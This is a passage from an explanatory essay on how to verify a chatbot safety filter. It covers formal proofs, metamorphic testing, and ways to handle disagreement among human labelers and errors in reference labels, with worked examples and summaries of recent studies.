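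Such proofs work for some practical systems. In Albarghouthi's collision-avoidance example, a small network scores each of an aircraft's possible maneuvers and chooses the one with the lowest score. Researchers checked, among other things, that the score for doing nothing stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a regular contest between tools for these proofs.

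*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why language models are harder to verify. The models' networks are so deep that the calculated ranges become too wide to be informative. Text also has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, because changing one word may preserve the meaning or reverse it.

The company can still prove some properties of its filter without analyzing the network. A few lines of ordinary code can block banned web addresses before a request reaches the network, and the company can prove that this code works. The code can also delete extra spaces, so that the network receives the same text whether or not the request contained them.

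For a single request, the company can sometimes test every variant. If a request has ten words with four synonyms each, there are 40 ways to replace one word, 720 ways to replace two, and almost 9.8 million ways to replace any number of them, which a computer could still test. A 20-word request with four synonyms per word has about 95 trillion variants.

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove something closer to "the filter blocks everything harmful". They trained three filters for toxic text. Each turns a text into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight wᵢ, and adds up the results and a constant b. If the sum is high enough, the filter flags the text. The researchers computed these lists for 10,000 texts known to be toxic and enclosed them in boxes, which set a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number. The lowest sum anywhere in a box is

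lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If even this sum were high enough, the filter would flag every text whose numbers fall inside the box. None of the three filters passed. But just running them on the known toxic texts would have revealed the failures, because they had given some of those texts scores of 0.07 or less out of 1.

Even a successful proof would have covered only the filter's last step, and only kinds of harm represented in the 10,000 texts. The requirement was mathematically precise, but it still came from examples. *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) learns requirements from examples on purpose. It trains a model on simulated driving to judge whether an autonomous vehicle is behaving correctly, though that model can also make mistakes.

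### Metamorphic testing

The company can test many properties that it cannot prove. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, checks whether a system's outputs on related inputs fit together. It is a kind of partial oracle. For the filter, it works like this:

1. The company takes an unlabeled request, such as "How can I open a locked car?"
2. It changes the request in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. It might paraphrase the question, translate it into German, or add "I want to steal it."
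3. It runs the filter on both versions.
4. It compares the verdicts. The paraphrase and the translation should get the same verdict as the original. If the filter blocks the original, it should also block the version that mentions stealing.
5. Someone reads a sample of the violations to check that each change had the intended effect.

If the filter blocks a question about how to open a locked car but passes a faithful paraphrase, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The company can detect the error without knowing which verdict is wrong or whether answering the question is harmful.

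Violations also give a lower bound on the number of errors, without anyone having to label requests. Suppose the filter gives different verdicts on a request and its paraphrase in 60 of 1,000 pairs. Then at least 60 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 3%, are wrong. But all 60 errors could be on the paraphrases, so the filter might still be right about every original request.

CheckList, introduced by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), made this kind of testing well known in language processing. It combines simple cases with known answers and two kinds of metamorphic test. In one, a change to the input should leave the output unchanged, and in the other, it should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to a message about an airline should not make a model rate the message as more positive. In a small study, people who used CheckList found almost three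 times as many bugs as people who did not.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from earlier research and applied 36 of them to three language models. The tasks included answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models violated the relations in 18% of about 560,000 tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

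Metamorphic tests work even for questions that have no right answer. For example, a model's politics should not depend on the language of the question, and testing this doesn't require deciding which political positions are correct. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked language models how they would vote on political proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the proposals, while a Mistral model did so on only 50%.

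The strongest models also do well on a task closer to the filter's. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They found that translating the user's request affects verdicts more than rewording it in English does, although the strongest models' error rates shift by about one percentage point at most. As a control, they changed only the spacing, because some models give different answers even to the same question.

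### When the relation itself is wrong

A violation shows an error only if the relation holds for the target function. Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real errors. The false ones often occurred because the change to the input had altered its meaning. For example, one relation introduced spelling mistakes and turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could not reasonably be expected to answer. In other cases, the program that compared the outputs did not recognize two equivalent answers. If 62% of the filter's 60 violations were real, the lower bound on its error rate would fall from 3% to about 1.9%.

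Paraphrases are especially hard to check. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open filters that judge a chatbot's replies. In one example, a filter gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Depending on the filter, 36% to 75% of the replies it confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe.

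Some of these may have been faulty paraphrases, because a small language model both wrote them and checked whether they kept the meaning. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of those the model accepted were close in meaning. A stricter cutoff raised this to 92%, but the model then rejected most of the pairs that were close in meaning. One of the published paraphrases turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". A filter could reasonably treat these differently, since the first excludes everybody and the second only people without permission.

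A badly chosen relation can also hide a fault. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) tried adding "all" before the names of groups, as in "all disabled people", to see whether models would give more biased answers. The change softened the tone of the questions, and the answers often looked less biased.

### Consistent but useless filters

A filter that blocks every request has all four properties in the table. It treats paraphrases alike, never becomes more lenient when a user states a harmful purpose, and blocks every banned address. The company could also require certain ordinary requests, such as one for a pasta recipe, to pass, but a filter that passed only those would meet this requirement.

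Pinneri and Louizos found a milder version of this problem when they trained filters to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. In one version of the training, the target was the average score of the paraphrases. The filters' verdicts became very stable, apparently because the filters leaned toward rating everything safe, and accuracy fell slightly. Another version, which used more cautiously chosen targets, also made the verdicts much more stable, but it raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average. They needed human labels to tell that the second version was better.

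Metamorphic tests also miss many errors, because a model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands the paraphrase in the same way. Cho and colleagues compared the models' answers to the original inputs with reference labels. The answers did not match the labels in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three quarters of those, the relation held anyway. Some of the mismatched answers may have been acceptable.

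Defenders of written properties can accept all of this and still argue that the properties, without replacing labels, reduce how much has to be determined by labels. Suppose a filter must allow or block each of 1,000 requests, which consist of 100 groups of ten paraphrases. Without any requirement, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign verdicts. If paraphrases must get the same verdict, there are 2¹⁰⁰, and one label per group is enough to choose between them. A filter that gives every request in a group the same verdict and is right about one of them is then right about the other nine.

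Monotonicity extends some labels to further examples. A request that is harmful without any stated purpose is still harmful when the user adds that he wants to hurt someone. A request that is harmless even with that addition is also harmless without it.

People still have to decide the 100 labels and think of the properties. For this reason, Albarghouthi, among other researchers, considers specification harder than verification. In an acceptance test, the 1,000 requests would also count as only 100 independent requests.

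## Treating disagreement among labelers as part of the target

The approaches so far mostly assume that each request has one right verdict, even if it takes experts, a rubric or a comparison of paraphrases to find it. A majority vote on the 150 requests that split the three labelers discards their disagreement. Some researchers consider this a mistake and would check a system against the spread of human judgments, or against the judgment of a group that the company names.

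### The case for several right answers

Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on a front door. One labeler calls the request harmful because a burglar could use the answer, and another calls it harmless because most people who ask are locked out. Both have read it carefully, and neither changes their mind after hearing the other. If "harmful" means what people intend by it, and these two intend slightly different things, there may be no further fact that makes one of them wrong. A reference label of "harmless" then records the company's decision. A filter that blocks the request departs from that decision, but this is not the kind of error a sorting program makes when it puts items in the wrong order.

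Aroyo and Welty (2015) made a similar argument in *Truth Is a Lie* about a task that seems more factual. They asked workers which relation between two medical terms a sentence expresses. One sentence described patients who show signs of a disease after receiving gadolinium agents, which doctors use in scans. Some workers chose "side effect" and others chose "cause". The two relations have different definitions, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed.

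Labelers disagreed about whether one sentence said that antibiotics treat typhus. It mentioned that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader can infer from this that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence does not state it. The labelers were unanimous about another sentence, which called antibiotics the first-line treatment. Their disagreement showed which sentence was unclear, and a single label for each would have hidden this.

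Aroyo and Welty also doubt the usual remedies, detailed guidelines and expert labelers. They found that more detailed guidelines make labelers agree without improving the labels, because people have to choose answers they don't believe. One set of guidelines told labelers to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in Washington counted as placing her there. Experts sometimes marked a relation because they knew it to be true, even though the sentence did not express it.

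The case for using the spread of judgments does not depend on Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. No vote can change whether two household cleaners produce a poisonous gas when mixed, but people's intentions differ on whether a chatbot should explain this to a stranger.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that come from disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers, and argues that they affect training and evaluation as well as the data. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and describe a "consensus trap", in which researchers still treat disagreement as technical noise.

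### Matching the spread of labels

The most direct way to include disagreement is to have a system predict what share of people would call a request harmful. Suppose the true share is 60%, and one system predicts 60% while another predicts 100%. Both agree with the majority, so they get the same ordinary accuracy score. The squared difference between the predicted and true shares is 0 for the first system and 0.4² = 0.16 for the second. The Brier score is the average of these squared differences over all requests, and lower is better.

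Estimating the true share takes more labelers than a majority vote usually uses. If 60% of people would call a request harmful, three random labelers will all agree 28% of the time, making the request look uncontested. In Aroyo and Welty's task, the distribution of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. Using 15 labelers for each of the 1,000 requests would require 15,000 judgments instead of 3,000.

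Another check needs fewer labels per request. Among all the requests for which the system predicts about 60%, about 60% of the labels should be "harmful". But a system can pass this check without telling any two requests apart. In the example, 300 of the 3,000 labels are "harmful", so a system that predicted 10% for every request would pass.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested whether AI models match the spread of answers. They used 300 TikTok posts related to a 2024 election in the German state of Saxony, all of which the platform had removed. People had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.667 for two questions, whether the post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, and Ruiz and colleagues scored the models on these against the majority vote. For the other three questions, they ran each model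 five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the labelers' share. These are the Brier scores of the medium-sized and largest models from two families, with sizes in billions of parameters:

| Question | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the post intolerant? | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Is it mainly meant to entertain? | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
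| Does it encourage reflection? | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

On intolerance, the question closest to the filter's, the larger model did worse in both families. The other two questions show no consistent pattern. The largest Qwen model did slightly better than the medium-sized one on both, while the largest Gemma model did clearly worse on one. On the two questions with high agreement, the largest models were the best or nearly the best of their families. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that tests with only consensus labels can overstate models' abilities. They suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them too confident, so all five runs give the same answer where people would disagree.

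These scores don't isolate disagreement, though. Ruiz and colleagues sorted questions, not posts, so the contested questions probably include many posts the labelers agreed on. A model that was wrong about those posts would also get a bad score. The scores are also poor in absolute terms. A program that answered 50% for every post would score at most 0.25, which is better than any model did on entertainment.

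*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ghost prediction" for a model's answer that no labeler gave. Such an answer is an error even if every labeler's view is valid. The filter in the example blocks 15 requests that no labeler marked as harmful and lets through none that all three marked as harmful, so its rate of ghost predictions is 1.5%. The rate tends to fall as labelers are added, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them agrees with the filter.

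Lai and colleagues tested four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of online posts. All four models became less certain as labelers disagreed more, as a company would want. But the larger models made ghost predictions more confidently than the smaller ones did.

### Predicting the verdict of a chosen jury

A share of 60% does not show who disagrees. If the 60% are mostly people whom a certain kind of post targets, a company may want to give their judgment more weight. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer decide whose judgments count, and in what proportion. Their system for detecting toxic comments works as follows:

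1. It starts from a dataset that records who gave each label, along with characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual labeler would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts how a customer would rate a film.
3. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, divided evenly among four racial groups.
4. The system draws labelers who fit this description and predicts each one's rating. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the juries' average ratings.
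5. The developer can see how each juror would vote, and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

A jury's composition can decide its verdict. Suppose the filter company has labels from parents and from security researchers, and the model predicts that 80% of the parents but only 30% of the researchers would call the lock-picking request harmful. On average, 55% of a jury of six parents and six researchers would call it harmful. With four parents and eight researchers, the average falls to 47%, which reverses the majority verdict.

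Predicting individuals also made the system more accurate. Its predictions of jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model trained on combined labels. It even predicted the combined labels better than the conventional model did, with an average error of 0.27 points compared with 0.41.

A predicted jury is still a weak standard for verification, because the predictions may be wrong in the same cases as the filter. The company can avoid this by specifying the population and the number of jurors in advance and recruiting real people for an ordinary acceptance test.

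### Letting labelers mark every reasonable answer

Juries and shares both treat each labeler as having one answer. But a labeler may think a request is harmful on one reasonable reading of the policy and harmless on another. A form with only two options forces this person to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this a forced choice. They propose asking instead for a response set, in which a labeler marks every answer they find reasonable.

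Suppose that 40% of labelers find only "harmful" reasonable, 20% find only "harmless" reasonable, and 40% accept both. The share of "harmful" labels then depends on what the last group does when it has to choose:

| Labelers' view | Share of labelers | "Harmful" labels if a quarter of those who accept both choose it | "Harmful" labels if three quarters do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only "harmful" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
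| Only "harmless" | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 70% |

The labels differ by 20 percentage points even though the labelers' views are the same. Different views can also produce the same labels. The result would be 50% if half of the labelers found only "harmful" reasonable and the other half only "harmless", but also if every labeler found both reasonable and tossed a coin.

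Guerdan and colleagues separate what happens between a view and a label into steps:

observed labels = F × (E × θ)

Here θ lists the share of labelers who hold each view. The error table E gives the probability that someone who would accept a certain set of answers on careful reading marks a different set. The table F gives the probability that someone who marks a certain set picks each answer when forced to choose one.

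Suppose that a quarter of the people who would accept both answers overlook the harmless reading. After this error, 50% of people accept only "harmful", 20% accept only "harmless" and 30% accept both. If half of those who still accept both choose "harmful", 65% of the labels are "harmful", compared with 60% without the error.

More labels of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Even if labelers make no errors, a two-option form gives the company only one number per request, the share of "harmful" labels. The company needs two numbers to work out the shares of the three views, which add up to 100%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, forced choices reveal the views only if the form has an option for every possible response set. For the filter, adding "both are reasonable" as a third option and telling labelers when to use it would be enough.

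### Choosing the wrong judge

How labelers choose when they accept both answers matters most when a company compares a model judge with people. In the example, 50% of people's forced choices are "harmful" if a quarter of those who accept both answers choose it. Suppose that judge A, over repeated runs, has the same views as the labelers but chooses "harmful" three quarters of the time when it accepts both answers, so 70% of its labels are "harmful". Judge B never accepts both answers and says "harmful" half of the time. By forced choices, judge B matches people perfectly and judge A is off by 20 points.

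Using response sets reverses this ranking. Among people, 80% include "harmful" in their set and 60% include "harmless". Judge A has the same figures, while judge B has 50% for each. If the company wants to block any request that at least 75% of people could reasonably call harmful, judge A correctly blocks this one and judge B lets it through.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this could matter by using nine commercial models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge on the toxicity task, but the standard method ranked it seventh.

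The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption about the human labelers. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues did not know the labelers' response sets. They calculated these sets for different values of the chance that a person who gave one answer, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the other. They took the range of values from the models, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. For the fluency of summaries, the chance ran from about 10% to 53% depending on the model. The experiment therefore shows how badly the standard method could mislead a company, but not how often it does. On some tasks, both methods chose the same judge.

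A company with old forced-choice labels does not have to replace all of them. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 ratings collected both as forced choices and as response sets were enough to estimate how people pick one answer when they would accept both, and to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If the company has only forced choices, it should compare the judge's distribution of answers with people's instead of comparing single labels, at least while few people would have accepted both answers.

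Marking every reasonable answer is more work for labelers, and their habits may differ in a new way. One person may accept any reading that somebody could defend, while another accepts only readings they find about as good as their own. Guerdan and colleagues also assume in their model that people with the same response set have the same habits, but they acknowledge that this may be false. For example, parents who accept both answers might choose "harmful" more often than security researchers who also accept both.

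### A separate truth for each labeler

If informed people can hold different views, it becomes unclear what a labeling error is. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, define it in relation to the person who gave the label. Under the usual assumption, item *j* has one true label μⱼ, and any other label is an error. In their alternative, labeler *i* has an individual truth:

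μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

μⱼ is the interpretation that people share, and δᵢⱼ is a lasting difference in how this labeler interprets the item. For example, one person may always consider "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does. Neither makes an error. But if both consider sarcasm offensive, and one of them keeps missing the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss", that person's labels are errors by their own standard.

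Finding such errors requires asking labelers about their own labels again. Chew and colleagues used an existing dataset in which four labelers had marked whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A label counted as an error if the person who had given it now rejected it.

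The two definitions gave opposite results for ambiguous items. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high for these items as for others, but the odds that labelers later rejected their own labels were about a third lower. Labelers seem to have had stable reasons for their answers where they disagreed with one another. However, the ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, because Chew and colleagues used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous.

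They also proposed a way to test whether a task has one shared truth. If everyone is aiming at the same answer, whether people accept a label should depend mainly on the item's difficulty. If people have separate truths, it should depend on who is judging and whose label it is, because some pairs of people will understand each other better than others. On the scale of their statistical model, the standard deviations were 1.08 across the people judging, 0.97 across items, and 0.48 across pairs of people.

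Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better, though they call this evidence, not proof. The evidence is fairly mixed. Differences between items mattered almost as much as differences between judges, and a strict judge may understand the sentences just as others do but demand a better explanation. The effect of particular pairings of judge and item is the most direct sign of different interpretations, but it was the smallest of the three. It also includes cases where people judged their own labels, so it may partly reflect that they found their own reasoning convincing.

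To apply this approach to the filter, the company would ask its labelers again after some weeks and keep only the labels they still support. If 60% of labelers still call the lock-picking request harmful and 40% call it harmless, blocking it is right for 60% of them. No single verdict can be right for all of them, but a filter with settings for each user could come closer.

A labeler can stand by a label that is poorly informed. For example, a labeler who doesn't know that a slang word refers to a drug will give the same wrong answer two months later. Chew and colleagues point out that a group of specialists and a group of novices can produce the same statistical pattern as two groups with different but equally valid interpretations.

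### Choosing whose judgments count

Critics can object that this approach moves the difficulty from defining "harmful" to choosing a population of labelers. A company that wants a permissive filter could recruit permissive labelers and report that the filter matches their judgments.

Gordon and colleagues reply that every method makes this choice, and that a majority vote only hides it. The vote reflects the largest group among whoever happened to label the data. In their study, 18 online community moderators chose juries to judge toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implicit in a large existing dataset, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using the moderators' juries reversed 14% of the verdicts.

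This is a good answer to anyone who considers a majority vote neutral, but it does not tell the company whom to put on the jury. For toxic comments, Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women and Black people a central place because they are common targets of harassment. The choice is harder for the filter because the people whom a dangerous answer could hurt are often not users of the chatbot, while needless refusals affect the users. The company can at least settle on a jury and publish that choice before the test, as it does with the number of allowed failures. It can also report how many verdicts would change with a different plausible jury, since the choice matters only for those requests.

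### Turning a spread into a decision

A filter has to block a request or pass it on, even if people are evenly divided. Defenders of this approach reply that the company can first measure how much people disagree, then decide separately how to act on it. It might block a request about nerve agents if 10% of people consider it harmful, but a request about locks only if 60% do. Guerdan and colleagues prefer response sets because they let whoever uses the verdicts decide the unclear cases, whereas with forced choices the labelers' habits have already decided them.

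A threshold gives each request a single reference label again, so the company can count failures. The company is then verifying a claim about people, for example that the filter blocks the requests that at least half of a certain population would call harmful.

Labels near the threshold remain unreliable. If 55% of the population would call a request harmful, a majority of 15 random labelers will call it harmless about 35% of the time. The company would need more labelers for such requests, or it could agree in advance not to count either verdict as a failure when the vote is close.

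### Ordinary mistakes in the spread

Some disagreement comes from labelers who misread a request or clicked the wrong button. If 3% of labelers mark a pasta recipe as harmful by accident, a system that exactly reproduces the distribution of labels will wrongly predict that 3% of people consider the recipe harmful.

Aroyo and Welty agree that some workers are careless, and use disagreement to find them. They record each worker's answers to a sentence as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each relation, and measure how far it is from the other workers' combined answers. They first remove the least clear sentences, so that nobody looks careless for disagreeing about those. A worker counts as low-quality only if they regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. Aroyo and Welty report that these measures are more than 90% effective.

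This protects a minority whose members agree with one another, but not someone who holds a view alone. If only one of 15 labelers knows what a slang word means, that labeler may look as careless as someone who answers at random. The company should therefore ask for a second judgment or a reason before it discards anyone's labels.

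## How far disagreement limits a claim that a system is correct

If two of three labelers call a request harmful and the third calls it harmless, a filter will contradict at least one of them whichever verdict it gives. Such disagreement limits how high the filter can score when the company compares it with individual labelers. It also casts doubt on the reference labels, since some of the labelers may be wrong.

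### The highest possible agreement

Suppose a share p of labelers would call a request harmful, and the company compares the filter's verdict with that of one labeler drawn at random. A filter that blocks the request agrees with this labeler with probability p, and one that lets it through agrees with probability 1 − p. A filter therefore agrees most often when it sides with the larger group on every request, and its agreement rate is then the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all requests.

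Two labelers drawn at random agree if both choose "harmful" or both choose "harmless", which has a probability of p² + (1 − p)². Here is an example:

| Share of requests | How labelers divide | Best possible agreement with one labeler | Agreement between two labelers |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 70% | Unanimous | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 80 to 20 | 80% | 68% |
| 10% | 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% |
| All requests | | 91% | 88.6% |

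No filter can agree with a random labeler on more than 91% of these requests. A filter can still exceed 88.6%, the rate at which labelers agree with each other, because it can match the majority label on every request, while every labeler is sometimes in the minority.

The company's original filter matches a randomly chosen labeler on 92.2% of the 1,000 requests, while two labelers match each other on only 90%. Yet the filter misses 10% of the requests that the majority considers harmful. Exceeding the rate of human agreement shows only that the filter's verdicts are close to the most common opinion. If most labelers misunderstand a slang term, a filter that misunderstands it too will score higher than one that understands it.

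High agreement among AI models doesn't establish that their answers are correct. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, a non-expert and a professional annotation team agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. Models may agree because they are right or because they share tendencies that people don't have, and we can't tell which without a reliable reference.

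The ceiling also depends on the reference. If the company compares the filter with the majority vote of three new labelers, the ceiling in the example is 92.9%, because a majority vote matches the larger group more often than one person does. If experts settle every label and the filter could in principle predict their decisions, the ceiling is 100%.

Estimating the ceiling takes many labels per request. Three labelers often agree on a request that divides the population, so a company that estimated each p from three votes would get a ceiling of about 94% on average, instead of 91%. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined this problem in a dataset of online comments with an average of 3.4 labels each. With seven categories of emotion, the estimated lowest possible error rate was 26% by one statistical method and 39% by another.

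The choice of method can decide whether a system seems to have reached its limit. Depending on the method, Inoshita estimated that between 38% and 103% of one classifier's errors were unavoidable. The upper figure is impossible, because it would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the unavoidable minimum. The only claim that held up under every check was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

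### What wrong labels do to an error rate

The ceiling holds whether or not requests have right answers. Now suppose that every request has one and that the reference labels are sometimes wrong. Let d be the share of requests on which the filter differs from the labels, e the share on which the labels are wrong, and x the share on which both happen. Since there are only two possible answers, the filter is right about the requests in x.

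The filter is wrong when it differs from a correct label, which happens on d − x of requests, and when it matches a wrong one, which happens on e − x:

true error = (d − x) + (e − x) = d + e − 2x

Since x is between 0 and the smaller of d and e, the true error is between |d − e| and d + e. If the filter differs from the labels on 4% of requests and 5% of the labels are wrong, its true error is between 1% and 9%. It is 1% if the filter is right every time it differs from a label, and 9% if it is wrong every time it differs and therefore repeats every wrong label.

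Labeling more requests does not narrow this range, because its width depends on the quality of the labels, not their number. Passing the 299-case acceptance test shows, at 95% confidence, that a filter differs from the labels on less than 1% of requests. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the filter's true error could still be almost 2%.

A perfect filter would differ from the labels on 5% of requests in the example, so a filter that differs on only 4% must be repeating some wrong labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker has finished talking on the telephone, makes this point about its own labels. About 97.1% of them are correct, so a model that scored much higher would be agreeing with labeling errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so label quality was not yet limiting its score. The 97.1% estimate comes from one listener's judgments of 197 clips,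 three of which turned out to be wrong judgments.

Without better labels, only an assumption about x can narrow the range. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that where the reference label is wrong, a model is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, x is then more than half of e, so the true error is less than d. In the example, the range shrinks from 1–9% to 1–4%.

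Xu and colleagues use this to test whether a model is more accurate than the average labeler, which also requires an upper limit on the labelers' accuracy. If two labelers are each right with probability a, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, then both are right with probability at least a². They agree whenever both are right, so a cannot exceed the square root of the rate at which they agree.

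If the filter's labelers are equally accurate, this limit is √0.90, or 94.9%. The filter agrees with the majority vote on 94.5% of requests, so it narrowly fails the test. Xu and colleagues found that some models for judging the sentiment of a text, or whether one sentence follows from another, passed. But Xu and colleagues' assumption is doubtful for a filter trained on labels from the same kind of people. The filter may well learn misunderstandings that those people share, and it would then be wrong about most of the requests they get wrong.

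### Reference answers that turn out to be wrong

Labels can be wrong surprisingly often, even when a right answer clearly exists. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, grading them against solutions by experts in each field. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems, but when the experts rechecked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions to all but one. With the solutions corrected, Astra scored 49 out of 50.

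A larger audit found the same problem in published tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks. They sorted apparent failures into model errors, grader errors, and flaws in the question or its reference answer. In the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 apparent failures were model errors. After the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions in a condensed matter benchmark and excluded one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

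For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by this model had been marked wrong. This selection favors the model, as does any review limited to disagreements. Some scores also rose partly because flawed questions were removed from the test. But the audit leaves little doubt that many of the original reference answers were unusable.

Reviewing a disagreement about language requires another judgment, whereas a disagreement in physics can be settled by redoing the calculation. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences about the minimum wage were arguments for it, against it, or neither. GPT-4o differed from the existing labels on 31 of 200 sentences. The researchers reviewed these and judged that only the labels were wrong in 13 cases, only GPT-4o in 17, and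 both in one. For a second model, o3-mini, they judged that only the labels were wrong in 10 of 35 cases.

Counting the 13 cases as correct would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues reject this figure because nobody checked the 169 sentences where the model's answer matched the label. GPT-4o was often right because it chose "neither" for sentences whose purpose was unclear outside the original discussion. Some of the original labels may therefore have depended on context missing from the sentences.

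### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

If the company knew why its labelers disagree, it would have a better idea of how many labels are wrong. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) investigates why physicians disagreed about whether chatbot answers met written criteria. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

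Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in verdicts into three parts. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for 2.4%. Differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, accounted for 15.8%. The model left the remaining 81.8% unexplained.

A few unusually strict or lenient physicians are probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered its rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criteria also matter less than one might infer from the 15.8% figure. They help predict whether an answer passes, but they account for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Neither the medical specialty nor the content of the text predicted disagreement well.

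However, only part of the 81.8% is disagreement, because the model has no term for the individual case. If every pair of physicians had agreed, with 77% of answers meeting their criteria and 23% failing, verdicts would still vary from case to case, and most of this variation could still be unexplained. As a rough estimate from the published figures, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. So a little under 60 of the 81.8 percentage points come from physicians judging the same case differently, and the rest from differences between cases.

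Even that part does not show how many cases are contested. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. Two very different situations would produce a disagreement rate of about 22.5%:

- In every case, 87% of physicians would give one verdict and 13% the other.
- In 45% of cases, physicians are evenly divided, and in the rest they are unanimous.

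Occasional carelessness could explain a pattern where 13% dissent on every case, but it could hardly explain an even split on nearly half the cases. More physicians per case would help distinguish these two patterns. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how many would have repeated their own verdicts.

The most useful result concerns two kinds of uncertainty. In a separate process, physicians had marked some conversations as lacking information or being ambiguously worded, and others as involving only real medical uncertainty, which more information from the user would not remove. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement among the 8,526 cases with such marks:

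| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

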